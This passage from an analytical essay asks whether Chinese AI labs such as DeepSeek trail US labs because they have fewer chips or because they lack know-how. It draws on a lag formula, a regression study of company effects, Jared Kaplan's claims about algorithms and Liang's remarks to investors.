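His figures for computing power are more specific. According to Zhang, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, so the company must have built V4 with far fewer. Liang believed the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models. In the transcript he says training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950, not counting chips for research. ChinaTalk recounts that Huawei had allotted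 DeepSeek 16,000.

Other companies are short of chips too. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Chips used to serve customers are not available for research, although releasing the weights lets other companies serve some of those customers.

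### What a shortage of chips would predict

Computing power may explain the whole gap, or the leaders' unpublished know-how may explain part of it. Telling these apart requires knowing how far behind a laboratory with equally good methods but fewer chips would be.

Suppose the leader has $D$ times as much computing power as the follower. Suppose also that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply each laboratory's effective computing power by $g$ every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

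$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln D}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

The table gives the result in months for Liang's twentyfold shortage and for the fivefold one that researchers at Alibaba and Z.ai described. The growth rates are illustrative.

| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Fivefold shortage | Twentyfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 33 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 16 months |
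| 30 times | 6 months | 11 months |

With tenfold annual growth, a twentyfold shortage of computing power implies a lag of 16 months. That is within Liang's range, so at this growth rate his figures are consistent with his claim that computing power explains the whole gap. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is much too short for computing power alone to explain. A four-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of only $10^{4/12}$, or 2.2 times, so something else must make up the remaining factor of nine. The Chinese laboratories may use their chips more efficiently, learn from American models' answers, or do better on benchmarks than in real work.

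If DeepSeek lacked know-how, its models should lag the leaders' by more than its shortage of computing power predicts. Most of the measured lags are shorter than that, which appears to favour Liang's view. But if the shortage is only fivefold and the true lag is 12 months or more, the shortage would account for about eight months and leave the rest unexplained. The answer therefore depends on how much computing power the leaders use and how much it improves a model.

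### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the second of these quantities. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated the computing power used in training as $c = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. They then fitted the equation

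$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score after a correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. The term $\delta_t$ captures progress shared by all developers in period $t$, and $\nu_j$ is the company effect, the part of performance associated with developer $j$ after accounting for computing power and date. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to model $i$.

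Ten times as much computing power would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds). Across all models, computing power explained 32 per cent of the variation in performance and company effects explained 14 to 18 per cent, while nearly half was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient in its use of computing power as one at the 10th, so a company's know-how did not ensure consistent results.

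Dividing a company effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into computing power. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives $10^{0.282/0.789} = 2.3$, which means that a small developer would have needed 2.3 times as much computing power to match it. The same calculation with the study's other coefficients gives these figures:

| Developer | Efficiency compared with small developers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times |
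| Meta | 5 times |
| Google | 6 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times |
| Anthropic | 9 times |
| OpenAI | 10 times |
| 01.AI | 23 times |
| Microsoft | 60 times |
| Nvidia | 61 times |

The 61-fold range comes largely from small models, and the companies at the bottom of the table did not lead the field. 01.AI soon gave up training very large models. Getting a high score from a small model is evidently a different skill from building the best model in the world.

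Computing power contributed most to progress at the frontier. The best model's score rose from 30.2 per cent in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6 per cent in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to computing power, +0.7 to shared progress and +0.3 to the difference between the two companies. The remaining −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used its computing power less well, by OpenAI's standards, than Llama 2 did by Meta's.

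The most relevant comparison for the gap between China and the United States is among large models from major developers, which the study also analysed separately. Its coefficients imply that OpenAI was about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, and Anthropic more than twice as efficient. With tenfold yearly growth, a fourfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of seven or eight months. But the standard error of OpenAI's coefficient is larger than the difference between the two companies, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

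The study lacks some of the evidence most relevant to this question. It leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they use to answer. It also ends in March 2025, before most of the work on agents. Its figures for the closed models' parameters and training tokens are an outside website's estimates. But computing power still dominated at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues excluded those estimates.

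### Why a company effect is not tacit knowledge

A company effect includes anything that makes one developer's models consistently better than their size and date predict, so it covers more than the insider skill that the phrase "secret sauce" suggests. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering excellence. A company can copy a dataset exactly, and it could write down most fine-tuning strategies quickly. Only engineering excellence is likely to be largely tacit knowledge.

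Teacher models can also distort the measurement. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the most efficient small model in one of the study's comparisons, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. A formula based on Minitron's own parameters and tokens leaves out the computing used to train the larger model, so some of what looks like Nvidia's know-how is computing power.

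Tacit knowledge can also be counted under the other terms. Only a team that can keep a very large training run stable will finish a very large model, so that skill appears in the data as computing power. Know-how that spreads to everyone within months appears as shared progress, and one group of engineers' unusually good work on a single model appears as a model effect. A company effect of 14 to 18 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much tacit knowledge matters.

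There is better evidence that the leaders keep some of their written knowledge secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company can remove only what someone has already put into words or numbers, so this knowledge is codified as well as secret. But Anthropic has an incentive to remove too much, since it loses nothing by withholding a harmless detail.

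### Kaplan's account from inside a leading laboratory

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disputes the view that computing power explains most of the recent progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan is unlikely to underrate scale, since he co-wrote the 2020 paper from which Mertens and colleagues took their formula for computing power.

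If the outside estimates for closed models are too high, the study overstates the contribution of computing power. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is $10^{27.6}$ operations, about 40 times Kaplan's threshold. If the true figure were ten times lower and the equation otherwise stayed the same, the contribution of computing power would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model's puzzling inefficiency would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Computing power would still be the largest single factor. However, Kaplan was writing about Anthropic's models, and OpenAI may have used far more computing power for GPT-4.5.

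Overestimating a leader's computing power would also hide its know-how. If a company reaches a given score with a tenth of the computing power that outsiders assume, it is ten times as efficient as it seems. Anthropic's and OpenAI's company effects could therefore be much larger than the study found, and so could their advantage over DeepSeek, whose published figures leave less room for error.

The two accounts also cover different things. The analysis by Mertens and colleagues stopped in early 2025 and excluded reasoning models, although the largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. When they added the ten reasoning models they had excluded, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale remained the largest factor. Kaplan can see Anthropic's real numbers, which no outsider can check. He is also describing how models improved over time. If every laboratory learns new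 methods quickly, those methods can drive progress without explaining why one laboratory is ahead of another.

His threshold also casts doubt on Liang's picture of the competition. If V4 uses about 50 billion parameters per token, the size at which Liang said DeepSeek was working, its 32 trillion training tokens imply

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.2 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

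Most Claude models of 2026 therefore took at most about ten times as much computing power as V4's initial training. A model with 800 billion active parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would take 16 times as much as V4 and exceed Kaplan's threshold. Liang was probably describing the largest American models, or repeating the kind of outside estimate that Kaplan considers too high.

If Kaplan is right, better methods matter more than Liang told his investors, and some of Anthropic's methods are unpublished. This makes a know-how gap more likely but does not prove one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others have efficient methods of their own. They could not have stayed within a few months of the leaders on most tests if the leaders' unpublished methods were many times better.

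### Data that takes time to make

Some of Liang's answers do not support his claim that computing power explains every difference. When an investor asked about the later stages of training, he said, in Momentum Works' translation, that the gap was mainly in high-quality labelled data. Capable people produce this data by writing example answers, grading a model's attempts or setting problems for it to practise on. Liang said that American companies had started earlier, while Chinese ones had worked on it seriously for only about half a year. He thought that neither money nor chips limited the pace, and that China would largely solve the problem within a year.

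Earlier in the same meeting he had blamed money, saying that labelling was too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital and cost as much in China as in the United States. DeepSeek was therefore starting with the cheaper kinds, he said. Both answers could be true if money limits how much data the company can eventually afford and time limits how fast it can build up the work. He may also have contradicted himself over a four-hour meeting.

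He added that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. This is surprising given how highly investors value them, and it suggests that the work needs judgement the company cannot easily buy from a contractor. An experienced programmer may be unable to explain what makes a solution elegant but can still choose the better of two. Recording thousands of such choices turns tacit knowledge into a dataset that anyone can copy, though deciding what to put in it takes skill.

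Moonshot's recent progress shows how much the later stages of training can contribute. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training after the initial stage. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot cut its lag by about a third without training a new base model. The extra training also used chips, so better data and reinforcement learning methods may not explain all of the improvement.

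American companies may also have data that labelling cannot replace. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A company with millions of people using its agents for paid work learns which attempts succeeded. A rival with the same chips and equally skilled staff could still lack those records. Distillation gives such a rival some of the benefit, because a strong model's answers can stand in for an expert's. This may be one reason Chinese companies would risk using it.

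A leading lab's own models are another advantage. Liang said DeepSeek now wants each model to be useful first to its own developers, so they can build the next one faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs. If an unreleased model does a large share of a company's research, it may contain know-how that once existed only in the company's staff. A follower limited to public models has a less capable assistant, regardless of whom it hires.

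DeepSeek's priorities also explain some of the difference. Liang said that better training could reduce hallucination, in which a model confidently states false things, but that DeepSeek regarded this as a product problem and had not treated it as urgent. DeepSeek would therefore lag on a test that penalises false answers, mostly because of that choice rather than a lack of chips or ability.

### Whether experience depends on computing power

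The gap in know-how may itself result from the gap in computing power, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that produce better algorithms. Liang attributed even the difference in talent to chips. In the transcript he adds that DeepSeek could force through a much larger training run but lacked the resources for the research needed beforehand to do it well. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress.

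The difference in final training runs may therefore understate the difference in experience. If Liang's twentyfold shortage is roughly right and most Claude models took at most ten times as much computing as V4, the American companies' advantage must be greater in their other uses of chips, which include serving customers as well as running experiments. Anthropic has proposed measuring, among other things, how a laboratory divides its computing power. Comparable figures from several companies would show how many more experiments the leaders run.

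Small experiments, such as those of Alibaba's Qwen team, are a partial substitute. Liang said that DeepSeek's most exploratory research needs very few chips. He compared it to a lucky dip, where nobody knows who will pull out something valuable. Latent attention began this way, as one young researcher's idea. But V4's engineers discovered their problem with extreme values while training V4 itself, and a laboratory that never trains a trillion-parameter model may never meet the problems that appear only at that size.

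If experience comes from large experiments, a company short of chips can compensate by hiring people who have already seen the results. Someone who has watched ten very large runs at OpenAI or Google remembers which ideas failed. That recruit would be worth more to a company with few chips than to one that could easily repeat the experiments. Hiring would then substitute for computing power, and a gap that looks like a shortage of chips could shrink when people change companies.

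How quickly new chips help would show which explanation is right. If computing power is all that is missing, a Chinese laboratory that obtains many more chips should catch up as soon as it has trained a larger model. If the laboratory also lacks experience, its first attempts at the new size should go badly and later ones better, delaying it by perhaps a year or two. DeepSeek may soon provide a test, since Liang hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters, roughly three times the size of its current model, at the end of 2026 or in 2027. A smooth run would support his account. If the run failed repeatedly until someone who had trained a model of that size elsewhere joined the team, that would be strong evidence that DeepSeek had lacked know-how as well as chips.
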